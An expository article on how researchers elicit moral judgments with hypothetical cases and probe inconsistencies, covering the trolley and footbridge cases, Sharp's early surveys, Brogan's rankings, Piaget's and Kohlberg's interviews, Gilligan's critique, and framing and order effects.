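# Eliciting moral judgments through hypothetical cases and questions about inconsistency

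## What questioning by cases is and what counts as an inconsistency

Questioning by cases is a method for finding out what people think is right and wrong. A researcher describes an invented situation in which somebody must act, asks whether the act would be permissible, and then asks the same about another situation that differs in some chosen respect. A person's verdict on one situation is called a case judgment. If two verdicts seem to conflict, the researcher points this out and sees how the person responds. Philosophers have argued this way since antiquity. As a research method it goes back to the end of the nineteenth century, when Frank Chapman Sharp began giving students written moral problems. Psychologists mostly use it to learn how people arrive at their verdicts, while philosophers use it to work out which verdicts are correct and which principles (general moral rules such as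 "save the greater number") they support.

The cases are artificial on purpose. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) preferred them to real controversies such as abortion or euthanasia because nobody has a personal stake in an invented case and researchers can alter one detail at a time. Philosophers also based many of their principles on verdicts about such cases, so researchers can check whether other people share those verdicts. Hauser and colleagues conceded that the approach covers only a fragment of moral psychology. It also concerns judgment rather than conduct, since people who call an act permissible have not said they would do it.

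### The steps of the procedure

In the full procedure, the researcher presents a case, records the verdict, changes one feature and records the new verdict, asks for a reason, points out any conflict, and finally records what the person does. Not every study completes all these steps.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, show how the earlier steps work in practice. Visitors to a website read 32 short scenarios and rated the main character's action on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In four of the scenarios, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and saving them means that one man dies. Frank pushes the man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path. Evan pulls a lever that drops him there. Jeff does not pull a lever that would keep the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever that sends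 the boxcar onto a side track and also drops the man onto that track. Evan's case differs from Frank's only in physical contact. It differs from Jeff's in that Evan acts rather than fails to act, and from Dennis's in that the man's fall is the means of the rescue rather than a side effect. If the ratings for two paired cases differ, the researcher has grounds for thinking that the altered feature made the difference.

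Cushman and colleagues then returned to pairs of cases that a person had rated differently in the expected direction. They showed the person both texts side by side, reminded them which act had seemed more permissible, and asked why. Coders gave each explanation one or more of five labels. The person might name a difference that accounted for the two ratings, name one that did not, be unable to explain the ratings, deny on reflection that the cases differed morally, or cite something else, such as a mistaken click or a fact that was not in the story.

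Nothing in that design suggests to people that they have contradicted themselves. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports a more direct version, a series of online experiments in which one group saw its earlier answers to paired cases, had to say whether those answers were consistent, and then answered again. Participants tended to bring their answers closer together, though many inconsistencies remained. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptáková, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to have a questioner point out inconsistencies. In its two experiments, with samples representative of the UK population, people recognised inconsistency in other people's judgments more often than in their own.

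### The trolley and the footbridge

The best-known pair of cases comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who took up a problem that Philippa Foot had raised. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) imagined a runaway trolley heading toward five workmen. You are walking by and can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In the companion case, you are standing on a footbridge above the track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man into its path. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming or killing one person would save several others. Thomson judged that you may throw the switch, but everyone she had asked about the footbridge case said that you may not push the man.

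Most people give the same pair of verdicts. Hauser and colleagues asked website visitors about versions of the two cases, and 89% said turning the train was permissible, while 11% said shoving the man was. The figures compare first answers from different people, about 2,600 in all, so the order of the questions cannot explain the gap.

Psychologists call a verdict utilitarian when the person accepts the sacrifice, because utilitarianism judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. They call it deontological when the person rejects the sacrifice, because deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even if they would produce the best outcome. The labels describe the answer and do not show that the person reasoned from either theory. The typical respondent, who would turn the trolley but not push the man, gives one verdict of each kind.

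### When two case judgments conflict

This typical respondent has not yet said anything inconsistent. Contradicting yourself means affirming and denying the same thing, and the two verdicts concern different acts. "Turning the trolley is permissible" and "pushing the man is not permissible" can both be true. They conflict only given a further premise, which can be of two kinds.

One source of inconsistency is a principle that the person accepts. Suppose the person also says that one should always save the greater number. Pushing the man would save the greater number, so the principle implies that one should push him, and therefore that pushing is permissible, which the person has denied. This derivation doesn't use the verdict on the switch, which agrees with the principle. The inconsistency is between the principle and the footbridge verdict alone. It also depends on the word "always". If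 the person had said that one should save the greater number other things being equal, nothing would follow until somebody showed that other things are equal on the footbridge.

The other kind of premise is that the two cases do not differ in any morally relevant way. Together with the requirement to treat like cases alike, this implies that turning and pushing are either both permissible or both impermissible, whether or not the person holds any view about numbers. In this sense, two case judgments conflict when they cannot both be correct unless there is a morally relevant difference between the cases.

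*Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* (Kumar and May) makes a matching distinction between principle reasoning and consistency reasoning. *Inconsistency in moral judgements* (Luptáková 2025) distinguishes "case-principle" from "case-case" inconsistency, but applies the first term to departures from principles that health planners commonly use. In a representative UK sample of 389 people, 44% did not always put the more severely ill first when the two groups of patients were equally large. Respondents who never accepted that rule can disagree with the planners without contradicting themselves.

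The premise that two cases are alike is also open to doubt, because the researcher usually supplies it. *Fallible but improvable* used pairs of cases that the researchers regarded as morally equivalent, collected answers on a six-point scale, and measured inconsistency as the gap between the two answers, from 0 to 5. Even a one-step gap adds to the score, and so do different answers from a person who saw a difference between the cases and thought it important.

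A difference between groups also does not show that anybody holds conflicting views. Hauser and colleagues wrote two further switch cases that differ only in whether hitting the one man is the means of saving the five or a side effect. In first answers alone, 56% permitted the act when the harm was a means and 72% when it was a side effect. Yet only 5.8% of the people who judged both cases in a single session gave different verdicts, which the researchers presumed was because the two texts looked so similar. The 16-point gap is good evidence that the feature affects verdicts, but not that many individuals would stand by both of the verdicts that produce it.

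### Four replies

The person in the earlier example would turn the trolley, would not push the man, and says that one should always save the greater number. Once the questioner points out the conflict, this person can reply in four ways.

The person can change a verdict. Agreeing to push would make both verdicts fit the principle. Refusing to turn the trolley would make the verdicts match each other but conflict with the principle, so the person would have to give up the principle too. Thomson's own views moved toward refusing to turn the trolley. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article on the later debate, records that Thomson came to think it had been a mistake to reject Foot's solution. On Thomson's reading, that solution rests on the thesis that killing one is worse than letting five die. A bystander who throws the switch kills one, and a bystander who does nothing lets five die, so the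 thesis implies that the bystander may not throw it. In 1985 Thomson had treated this implication as a refutation.

The person can change the principle instead, for example to "save the greater number unless you have to use somebody's body to do it". Both verdicts then fit the principle. An exception made to fit two cases is suspect, so the usual check is to try it on others. In one case from Thomson's paper, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor and distributing the organs. The amended principle forbids this, and everyone Thomson asked agreed that the surgeon may not operate. In Thomson's loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so that only the one man's body keeps the trolley from reaching them. The amended principle therefore forbids turning the trolley, but Thomson still thought it permissible, because an extra bit of track could hardly make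 a major moral difference.

Another reply is to name a relevant difference, and most of Thomson's paper is a search for one. Thomson proposed that the bystander saves the five by making what threatens them threaten one person instead, and does so by means that do not themselves infringe that person's rights. Turning a trolley onto a man's track does him no wrong if it somehow misses him, whereas shoving a man off a footbridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Making him fall by wobbling the handrail also fails this test, even though wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights, because Thomson counted as means everything you must succeed in doing for the trolley to threaten him, including toppling him. Thomson admitted it was unclear why morality should make an exception for redirected threats and for nothing else.

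If the proposal is right, the cases are not alike, and the case-case conflict disappears. But the person in the example said "always", and a principle without exceptions applies however the cases differ, so this person also has to qualify the principle.

The person can also leave the conflict unresolved. Some of the people whom Hauser and colleagues questioned defended turning the train by counting lives and rejected the shove because killing is wrong, but did not say why the number of lives decides one case and not the other. Perhaps they did not notice the conflict. But leaving it unresolved can also be reasonable for someone who is more confident in both verdicts and the principle than in any way of revising them. Hämäläinen (2020) goes further in *Inconsistency in Ethics*, arguing that inconsistency, properly understood, can be productive. Still, the person has no settled way to decide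 a new case if the principle supports one answer and the footbridge verdict supports another.

People sometimes avoid all four by changing the facts of the case, for instance by objecting that a man's body could not stop a train. Hauser and colleagues set such answers aside because the person is no longer judging the case as written.

### Socratic questioning and reflective equilibrium

Socratic questioning is an older form of questioning by cases. It is named after Socrates as Plato portrays him, who draws out what people believe and then shows them that their beliefs conflict. Early in Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus is ready to say that justice is telling the truth and returning what one has received. Socrates asks about a friend who lent you weapons while sane and wants them back after going mad. Cephalus agrees that you should not return them, so the definition fails. Socrates supplied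 the case, but Cephalus himself accepts both of the conflicting claims, so he cannot dismiss either as someone else's opinion.

In that exchange the person revises the principle. Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), allows a person to revise both principles and judgments until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow form from a wide one. In the narrow form, the person looks for principles that match the initial judgments and makes only minor corrections to those judgments. In the wide form, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, and may end up abandoning judgments that seemed secure at the start. The method therefore allows someone to study the case for utilitarianism at length and come to accept pushing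 the man.

Rawls's process starts only from considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. He would also discard judgments made with hesitation. The screening in an online survey is much looser. Cushman and colleagues excluded people who finished any scenario in under four seconds, or who judged it permissible to let five people die when somebody could have saved them without sacrificing anything. Two survey answers may therefore conflict only because one of them was hasty, so such a conflict is easier to dismiss than one between two considered judgments.

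### Two senses of reliability

A person can reach equilibrium and still be wrong, and here the word "reliable" causes trouble, because psychologists and philosophers use it differently.

A measurement procedure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Stability, which means giving the same answer to the same case on different occasions, is one form of reliability, and agreement between coders is another. Cushman and colleagues' two coders agreed 89% of the time on whether an explanation accounted for the person's ratings, and equally often on whether it offered a principle that failed to do so. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 for the first question and only 0.32 for the second. Failed explanations were rare, so two coders who nearly always answered "no" to the second question would agree most of the time whatever they had read.

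In philosophy, a way of judging is reliable if it tends to give correct verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* uses this sense when it describes attempts to separate reliable intuitions from unreliable ones, for example by finding out which ones change with the order of the questions.

Someone who rejects pushing the man ten times out of ten is perfectly reliable in the measurement sense but may still be mistaken. Instability is better evidence of error than stability is of correctness. If the question has a correct answer, a person who gives opposite verdicts on the same case was mistaken at least once. Opposite verdicts on two different cases support that conclusion only if the cases are alike in every morally relevant respect. Anyone who cites such verdicts as evidence that people judge badly first has to argue that the cases are alike in this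 way.

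## Written cases followed by interviews, from Sharp to Kohlberg

In 1898 Frank Chapman Sharp, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, published *An Objective Study of Some Moral Judgments*, based on answers students there had given to ten written moral problems. Sharp thought ethics needed observations of how people actually judge more urgently than another system, because a system in the end only reflects its author's personality. In *Literaturbericht*, the German reviewer Barth (1899) called the procedure experimental ethics and hoped others would imitate it.

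### Sharp's ten cases

The 152 students, men and women, had not yet taken an ethics course. One case concerned John Howard, the reformer of English prisons, whose son would go to ruin unless Howard brought him up. Sharp stipulated that Howard could not do this and also continue the reforms, and asked whether he should have devoted himself to his son or to the prisons. For some cases, Sharp also changed the circumstances and asked again, as researchers later did with the trolley and footbridge cases.

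The Howard case sets a father's duty to his own child against the good he could do for a great many strangers, which makes it different from a sacrificial dilemma. Howard was also a real man, so a student who knew what he had achieved could judge with hindsight.

Sharp received about 1,500 answers. He sorted them by how certain the student was and, where the student had noted it, how quickly the student had decided, but mainly by what he called ethical type. Students of the utilitarian type looked at the results of an act, while those he called intuitionalists or aesthetic judges looked at the motives behind it. According to Barth, 9 students judged purely by results and 4 purely by motives, while the remaining 139 used both. Overall, the students relied less on motives than on results.

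The 139 did not necessarily contradict themselves, since someone who judges one case by its results and another by its motives may believe that both matter. The count also depends on the number of cases. Suppose a student has a 90% chance of judging each case by its results, independently of the other cases. The chance of judging all ten that way is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so roughly two in three such students would land in the mixed group despite a strong leaning. The figures are good evidence that few people apply a single standard without exception, but much weaker evidence of how strongly people lean one way or the other.

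Sharp did find more direct inconsistency when some students gave different verdicts on like cases, and he took this to refute Kant's doctrine that conscience cannot err. The refutation seems too quick, because Kant allowed that people can be wrong about whether an act is a duty. He thought they could not be wrong about whether they had asked themselves the question at all. The students were judging what somebody ought to do, which is where Kant expected mistakes. Their contradictions are better evidence against the view, which Kant did not hold, that an honest person's verdict on a case must be correct.

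### Interviews and the switchman

Sharp returned to the method in *A Study of the Influence of Custom on the Moral Judgment* (1908). This time he compared 93 liberal arts students with 50 agriculture students, who had had much less formal education, and he supplemented the written answers with interviews. One case, in which a railway switchman has to choose between saving a train and saving his own child, resembles the trolley problem, which came about sixty years later.

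The switchman case also shows why a written verdict may need an interview. Sharp's switchman has a duty that comes with his post, and the person at risk is his child, whereas Thomson's bystander has no special responsibility for the railway and no tie to the man on the side track. A student who says the switchman must save the train may be counting lives, or may think that a man who accepts such a post has promised to protect the passengers even if he loses his child. A student who says he may save the child might think this right, or might only think that nobody could blame him. The written answer is the same in each pair, so an interviewer has to ask a further question to find out which view the student holds.

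Sharp was a utilitarian and believed that his surveys confirmed utilitarianism. He took them to show that people judge by welfare more than by custom. But even if most people do judge acts by their effect on welfare, that describes how they think and does not show that they are right. Custom may also influence judgments about welfare, since people can learn from those around them which effects to care about and whose welfare to count. Comparing students with different amounts of schooling helps a little to separate custom from welfare, but all of them were young people at one American university and presumably shared many customs.

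### Brogan's rankings

Albert Brogan, a philosopher at the University of Texas, wanted to replace Sharp's kind of survey with something more exact. In *Problems and Methods in Statistical Ethics* (1926), he called studies of cases useful but incomplete. He held that every fact about value is at bottom a fact about which things are better or worse than others. If so, a survey of what people consider right or wrong misses the structure of their values, and researchers should collect rankings and measure how closely the rankings agree. Sharp had counted answers but, as far as Brogan could find, had never calculated a correlation.

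Brogan was also wary of lists drawn up by the investigator, because they give people no fair chance to say what is on their minds. For *A Study in Statistical Ethics* (1923), he therefore asked Texas students to name the ten worst practices among students at the university, and kept the sixteen they mentioned most. These ranged from cheating and stealing to dancing and Sabbath breaking. Then 242 men and 292 women, possibly including some of the same students, anonymously ranked the sixteen from worst to least bad.

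Brogan compared the men's average ranking of the sixteen practices with the women's by squaring the difference between each practice's two ranks and adding up the squares. The sum is 0 if the rankings are identical, about 680 if they are unrelated, and 1,360 if one is the reverse of the other. Dividing the sum by 680 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the correlation. The actual sum was 16, so the correlation was 0.98. Rankings from Chicago, Kansas and Wisconsin agreed almost as well. The only real disagreement was over Sabbath breaking, which ranked eighth or ninth in Texas and fourteenth at the three northern universities.

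Brogan described this as overwhelming uniformity, but the uniformity is between group averages. Individual men's rankings differed from the men's average by a mean of 2.78 ranks per practice, and individual women's differed from the women's average by 2.51. If everybody had ranked at random, the figure would have been about 4. Individuals therefore agreed more than they would have by chance, but much less than 0.98 suggests, because averaging over hundreds of people removes most of their differences. Brogan acknowledged that he had mapped only "moral mediocrity" and had not yet studied people as individuals.

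A ranking also cannot reveal the contradictions that made Sharp's answers interesting. A student who puts sixteen practices in a single order cannot contradict himself, because if he ranks lying as worse than gambling and gambling as worse than swearing, he has also ranked lying as worse than swearing. Nor does the ranking show what he would say if somebody had to lie to prevent a theft. Brogan ranked practices partly because he found it very difficult to describe a single act so that it did not turn into "that sort of an action". This difficulty is a fair warning to anyone who writes cases, but it is less clearly a reason to stop using them.

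Brogan wanted to know which standards people were using, and he saw two ways to find out. A researcher could ask each student the reason for each rank, or could correlate the ranking for badness with rankings made explicitly by some standard, such as the amount of unhappiness a practice causes. Brogan thought the correlations more scientific, but they can't separate two standards that produce much the same order. Stealing, for example, ranks high for both the harm it does and the rights it violates, so a correlation would support both explanations. The psychologists who did most to develop the method after Sharp asked people for their reasons.

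### Piaget's clinical interview

In the 1920s, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget developed a way of interviewing children while studying how they explain dreams, the weather and the movements of the sun. He called it the clinical method, after the way a psychiatrist examines a patient. The interviewer begins with a prepared question, but each answer determines what to ask next. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget applied it to lying, punishment, fairness and the rules of marbles.

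To ask about blame, he used pairs of short stories. In one pair, a boy named John opens the dining-room door when his family calls him to dinner. He does not know that a tray with fifteen cups is behind it, and all fifteen break. A boy named Henry tries to get some jam out of a cupboard while his mother is out, and knocks over one cup. The interviewer has the child retell both stories to check that the child understood them, then asks whether the two boys are equally naughty, which of them is naughtier, and why. Depending on the answer, the interviewer might also ask which boy the child would punish more, or go back to a detail the child left out.

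Younger children often said that John was naughtier because he had broken more cups, while older children more often chose Henry. Piaget reported that the children who judged by damage were about seven on average, and those who judged by intention were about nine. The same child could judge by damage in one story and by intention in the next, so he did not think that children switched standards all at once.

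The stories are a flawed test because they vary intention and damage together. John means no harm but does a lot of damage, while Henry is doing something he shouldn't but does little. A child who picks John may well have noticed Henry's intention and given it less weight than fourteen extra cups. Testing whether a child considers intentions at all requires keeping the damage the same and changing only the intention, as later experimenters did.

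Piaget was more careful about the interview itself, and his warnings apply to adults too. In *The Child's Conception of the World* he distinguished five kinds of answer. A bored child may say whatever comes to mind. Some children invent a story they don't believe, and others pick up the answer from the way the interviewer asks the question. A child may also work out an answer on the spot to a question they had never considered, or report a belief they already hold. Piaget thought that the first three kinds were of little use and that a good interviewer could often detect them. For instance, children tend to abandon an answer the interviewer has suggested when the interviewer then suggests a different one.

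An answer worked out on the spot is harder to classify. It is the child's own and shows how the child thinks, but it didn't exist before the question. In later terms, it expresses a constructed value. Moral interviews probably produce many such answers, since few people have thought about trays behind doors or about switchmen before being asked. This didn't trouble Piaget, who wanted to know how children reason, but it is more of a concern for a researcher who wants to know what a person already values.

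### The Heinz dilemma and its probes

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg adapted Piaget's approach for older children and adults, beginning with his 1958 doctoral dissertation on boys from the Chicago area. The method grew into the Moral Judgment Interview, which has three parallel forms of three dilemmas each. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer, and a local druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist charges ten times what the drug costs to make. Heinz can borrow only half the price, and the druggist refuses to sell the drug for less or let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the store to steal it.

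The interviewer reads the story aloud and asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, and why or why not. The interviewer then asks a fixed series of follow-up questions, called probes. Does Heinz have a duty to steal the drug? Should he steal it if he does not love his wife? Should he steal it for a dying stranger, or for a dying pet he loves? Stealing is against the law, so does that make it morally wrong? Should people in general do everything they can to obey the law? After each answer, the interviewer can ask for a reason or ask what the person means by a word such as "fair".

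Several of these probes change one feature of the story and keep the rest, as the switch and footbridge cases do. Someone who says that Heinz should steal because life is worth more than property has stated a principle that also covers a stranger. If this person then says that Heinz should not steal for a stranger, the verdict conflicts with the principle. The interviewer tries to get the person to explain the first answer more fully and does not press the conflict as Socrates would have. The explanation is meant to let a scorer tell whether "life is worth more" meant that every life has a claim on everybody, or only that Heinz would miss his wife.

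### Scoring the reasons

Kohlberg disregarded the verdict in assigning a score. He believed that people's moral reasoning develops through stages in a fixed order, and that a person at any stage could argue for stealing or against it. Invented examples for the Heinz case make this easier to see:

| Stage | What matters most | A reason to steal | A reason not to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obedience and avoiding punishment | He will get into trouble if he lets her die | He will go to prison |
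| 2 | One's own interests and fair exchange | He needs her, and she would do it for him | The druggist is in business to make money |
| 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of others | A good husband looks after his wife | A decent man does not steal |
| 4 | Keeping society and its laws working | He took on a binding obligation when he married | If everyone made exceptions, the law would collapse |
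| 5 | Rights and rules that any fair-minded person could accept | The right to life comes before the right to property | A law that protects everyone's rights deserves respect even here |

Kohlberg also described a sixth stage, based on universal ethical principles, but the final scoring manual omits it because his team found too few people who reasoned that way.

Colby and Kohlberg's 1987 manual, *The Measurement of Moral Judgment*, turns this idea into a procedure. Each dilemma sets two issues against each other, such as life and law in the Heinz case. The scorer first sorts everything the person said by the issue it supports, so reasons for stealing go under life and reasons against it go under law. The scorer then compares each complete moral reason with the manual's model reasons, which are classified by stage. A reason counts only if its underlying idea, not just its wording, matches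 a model closely enough. Finally, the scorer assigns a stage to each issue and combines the results from all three dilemmas, giving somewhat more weight to the issues the person chose. This produces an overall stage and an average score from 100, for pure stage 1 reasoning, to 500, for pure stage 5.

Separating the reason from the verdict solves one of Sharp's problems, because two people who give the same answer about the switchman for different reasons would get different scores. The separation is not quite complete, since Kohlberg expected people at the highest stages to reach the same verdict in many dilemmas. It also makes the score less useful for learning what a person values, because two people with the same score may disagree about whether Heinz should steal and about nearly everything else a voter or a friend would want to know about their morals.

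The scoring also assumes that the reasons people give are the ones that led them to their verdict. If people find their reasons only after reaching a verdict, the interview measures how well they can defend a judgment and may be poor evidence of how they arrived at it. Moral dumbfounding, in which people hold to a verdict while admitting that they can give no reason for it, makes this more than a theoretical worry. The method also favours articulate people, because Kohlberg's scorers can work only with what people put into words. James Rest's Defining Issues Test, a written alternative from the 1970s, avoids some of this by having people rate and rank ready-made considerations. People tend to score higher on it than in Kohlberg's interview, presumably because recognising a good argument is easier than producing one.

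### Agreement between scorers and over time

Early users of the interview had much less guidance than the 1987 manual later provided. In a 1974 review, Kurtines and Greif complained that researchers used different selections of dilemmas, that scoring required a great deal of personal judgment, and that the published work contained too little evidence that the scores were reliable. Rubin and Trotter (1977) tested the interview on schoolchildren and found a low test-retest correlation over a short interval.

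Kohlberg's group revised the scoring, partly in response to such criticism, and reported far better figures. In *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues reported correlations between scorers of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92 for the three forms of the interview. When they interviewed 43 people twice, a few weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. They also reinterviewed 58 of Kohlberg's original boys every three or four years for about twenty years. Nobody skipped a stage, and only a small percentage of scores went down from one interview to the next.

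Such high correlations are unusual for an interview, and the participants' wide age range may partly explain them. The 43 people were between 8 and 28 years old. A test-retest correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, with the rest coming from chance. If lasting differences contribute 96 units of variance and chance contributes 4, the correlation is 0.96. If the same test is given to children of similar age, among whom lasting differences contribute only a tenth as much, or 9.6 units, the correlation falls to 9.6 divided by 13.6, or about 0.71, although the test is just as precise. Rubin and Trotter's children were much closer together in age. Their narrower age range and the change in scoring may each account for some of the gap between their result and the later ones, but it is difficult to say how much.

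The long study also deserves some caution as a test of the theory. The team developed the scoring manual from interviews with seven of the participants and then scored the others without knowing their ages or identities, so the results for the others are evidence for the sequence. But the researchers had revised the scoring over many years, expecting development to go upward one stage at a time, and earlier versions had shown more exceptions. Some of the regularity may therefore have come from how they defined a stage rather than from the boys' development.

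These correlations measure the stability of reasoning scores. Someone could say in March that Heinz should steal because a good husband looks after his wife, and in April that he should not because a decent man does not steal. Both interviews could receive a stage 3 score and count as perfect agreement. A correlation of 0.96 therefore does not show that people would repeat their judgments about the cases.

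### Gilligan's objection

Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had mistaken one kind of moral thinking for the whole of morality. Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys. The higher stages are about rights, rules and justice, while concern for relationships and for not hurting people appears mainly at stage 3. Gilligan thought that many women approach moral problems through care and responsibility for others, and that Kohlberg's scoring would rate this approach as less developed.

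The best-known evidence in the book is a comparison of two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake thinks Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money, and he compares the dilemma to a math problem with humans. Amy thinks Heinz should not steal it, but that his wife should not die either. She suggests that he might borrow the money, or that he and his wife could talk it over with the druggist. She reasons that if he stole the drug, he might go to prison, and then he could not help his wife if she became ill again. Amy scores about a full stage lower than Jake on Kohlberg's scale. As the interviewer keeps repeating the question, she becomes less sure of herself.

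Gilligan argues that the two children are answering different questions. The interviewer is asking whether Heinz *should* steal the drug, but Amy takes the question to be whether he should *steal* it or do something else. This seems to be a sound criticism of the interview whether or not the sexes differ, which two children cannot establish. Amy's answer is enough to show that a person can give a sensible answer that doesn't fit well into the scoring.

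Later research has mostly not supported the claim about women's scores. Walker's 1984 review found no significant difference between the sexes in most samples. Where men scored higher, they had often had more education or better jobs than the women in the same study, which could explain the gap. Gilligan responded that equal scores were irrelevant, because women can learn to argue in terms of justice, and a test that measures only reasoning about justice cannot show how people would frame a problem on their own.

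Later researchers therefore measured the use of care and justice reasoning directly. Jaffee and Hyde combined 113 such studies in 2000 and found small differences in the direction Gilligan had predicted. Women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on care reasoning, and men scored 0.19 higher on justice reasoning. If scores follow a normal curve, the average woman uses more care reasoning than about 61% of men, compared with 50% if the sexes did not differ. Most people of either sex use both kinds of reasoning, and which they use depends a good deal on the problem.

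Kohlberg accepted part of the criticism. In a 1983 work with Levine and Hewer, he agreed that care and responsibility belong to morality, and described his stages as an account of reasoning about justice in particular. Amy's interview is then a poor sample of her reasoning about justice, because she spent it looking for a way to avoid the choice. Kohlberg's interviewers held people to the choice, much as Hauser and colleagues set aside answers that changed the facts of a trolley case. This is reasonable for finding out how a person weighs life against property, but it leaves out people whose first moral response to a dilemma is to look for a third option, which is often the best thing to do outside an interview.

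## How answers change with wording, order and time

Kohlberg's stable scores don't establish whether people judge the same case the same way each time. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some change the wording or order of the cases to look for a framing effect, which is a change of answer caused by details that make no moral difference. Others ask about the same case, unchanged, a week later.

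Some effects of wording come from differences in meaning and are not framing effects. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara and colleagues (2010) gave people 15 short cases and asked about the acts using one of four adjectives. People were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This need not mean they were confused, since an act can be wrong without being blameworthy, as some might say of Sharp's switchman. The result is mainly a reason not to compare percentages from studies that used different words.

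Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied whether a question described an act in terms of the people it would save or the people it would kill, a difference that seems morally irrelevant. They found that wording and order both affected answers, though the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

### What a difference between groups can show

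Most experiments on framing give each wording to a different group, so the difference between the groups shows only the minimum share of people the wording would affect. For example, 72% of Hauser's participants permitted the side-effect version of the switch case and 56% permitted the means version, although the difference between the versions may well matter morally. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 16% of people would answer the two versions differently.

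The true share of people whose answer depends on the wording could be as high as 72%. This would happen if 44% of people would permit only the side-effect version, 28% would permit only the other version, and the remaining 28% would permit both. The group percentages would still be 72 and 56, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For the same reason, two groups can have identical percentages even if many of their members would have answered differently under the other wording.

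Researchers can address this by giving both versions to the same people, but the first answer can then influence the second. That probably happened with Hauser's two cases, since only 5.8% of those who judged both gave different verdicts, well below the 16% minimum. Researchers can leave a week or two between the versions so that people forget the first one, but some answers will then change for reasons unrelated to the wording.

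Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, pointed out that all earlier experiments on moral framing had compared different groups of people. They argued that these comparisons alone could not accurately estimate how much framing affects moral judgment, so they tested four types of framing effect on the same people. They concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability, in the philosophical sense, of some moral judgments. Several philosophers and psychologists had made a stronger claim based on group comparisons, that many moral judgments are unreliable.

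In the largest experiment in *Fallible but improvable*, 1,313 people judged five pairs of supposedly equivalent cases, and the same person's two answers differed on 62% of the pairs. The differences were mostly modest, with an average gap over all pairs of about one point on the six-point scale. That works out to about 1.7 points for the pairs where the answers differed.

### Order effects among philosophers

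Professional philosophers have more practice with such cases than almost anyone. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether this makes them harder to sway, comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Most people in both groups had doctorates.

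Each person judged two runaway boxcar cases in random order. One was a switch case, and in the other someone either pushes a man into the boxcar's path or pulls a lever that drops him there. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The switch case averaged 3.2, slightly on the good side, when people saw it first, and 4.2, slightly on the bad side, when they had already judged the push or the drop. Ratings of the push changed less with order, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second.

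The order affected whether people treated the two cases alike. When the switch came first, 24% gave the switch and the push the same rating, compared with 45% when the push came first. For the switch and the drop, 46% gave the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 70% when the drop came first.

One plausible explanation is that people who have just condemned the push notice that the switch also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly to be consistent. The order effect would then come partly from the wish to treat like cases alike, which questioning by cases depends on. But people who start with the switch mostly still condemn the push, so the same wish leads to different verdicts depending on which case came first. This makes it harder to use the verdicts as evidence for a principle.

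Order affected the philosophers about as much as the other academics, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small advantage for philosophers. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. Order may sway specialists more, but the comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference could be due to chance.

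Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about how they would respond to variants of each case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two cases equally, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. This is fairly good evidence that asking people to think carefully does not remove the order effect. It is weaker evidence about the far longer process of reaching reflective equilibrium.

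The same participants also answered a version of a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme will save 200 people. The other is a gamble, with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saving nobody. A second wording describes the same outcomes by the number of deaths, so that 600 people die under the first programme. Some participants instead read about a nuclear meltdown, with different numbers. Among philosophers answering their first problem of this kind, 79% chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 32% when it was about people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. By the reasoning given earlier, the wording would change the answer of at least 47% of the philosophers.

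The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be reasonable. People might take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 will die" to mean at least 600, in which case the safe programme is better under the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that this reading should affect answers to a given wording equally, whether people see it first or second. But people who saw a wording second gave answers closer to those of people who saw the opposite wording first, as if they were partly sticking with their earlier choice. The reply seems convincing against Mandel's explanation, although the researchers allowed that the answers might be defended as rational in some other way.

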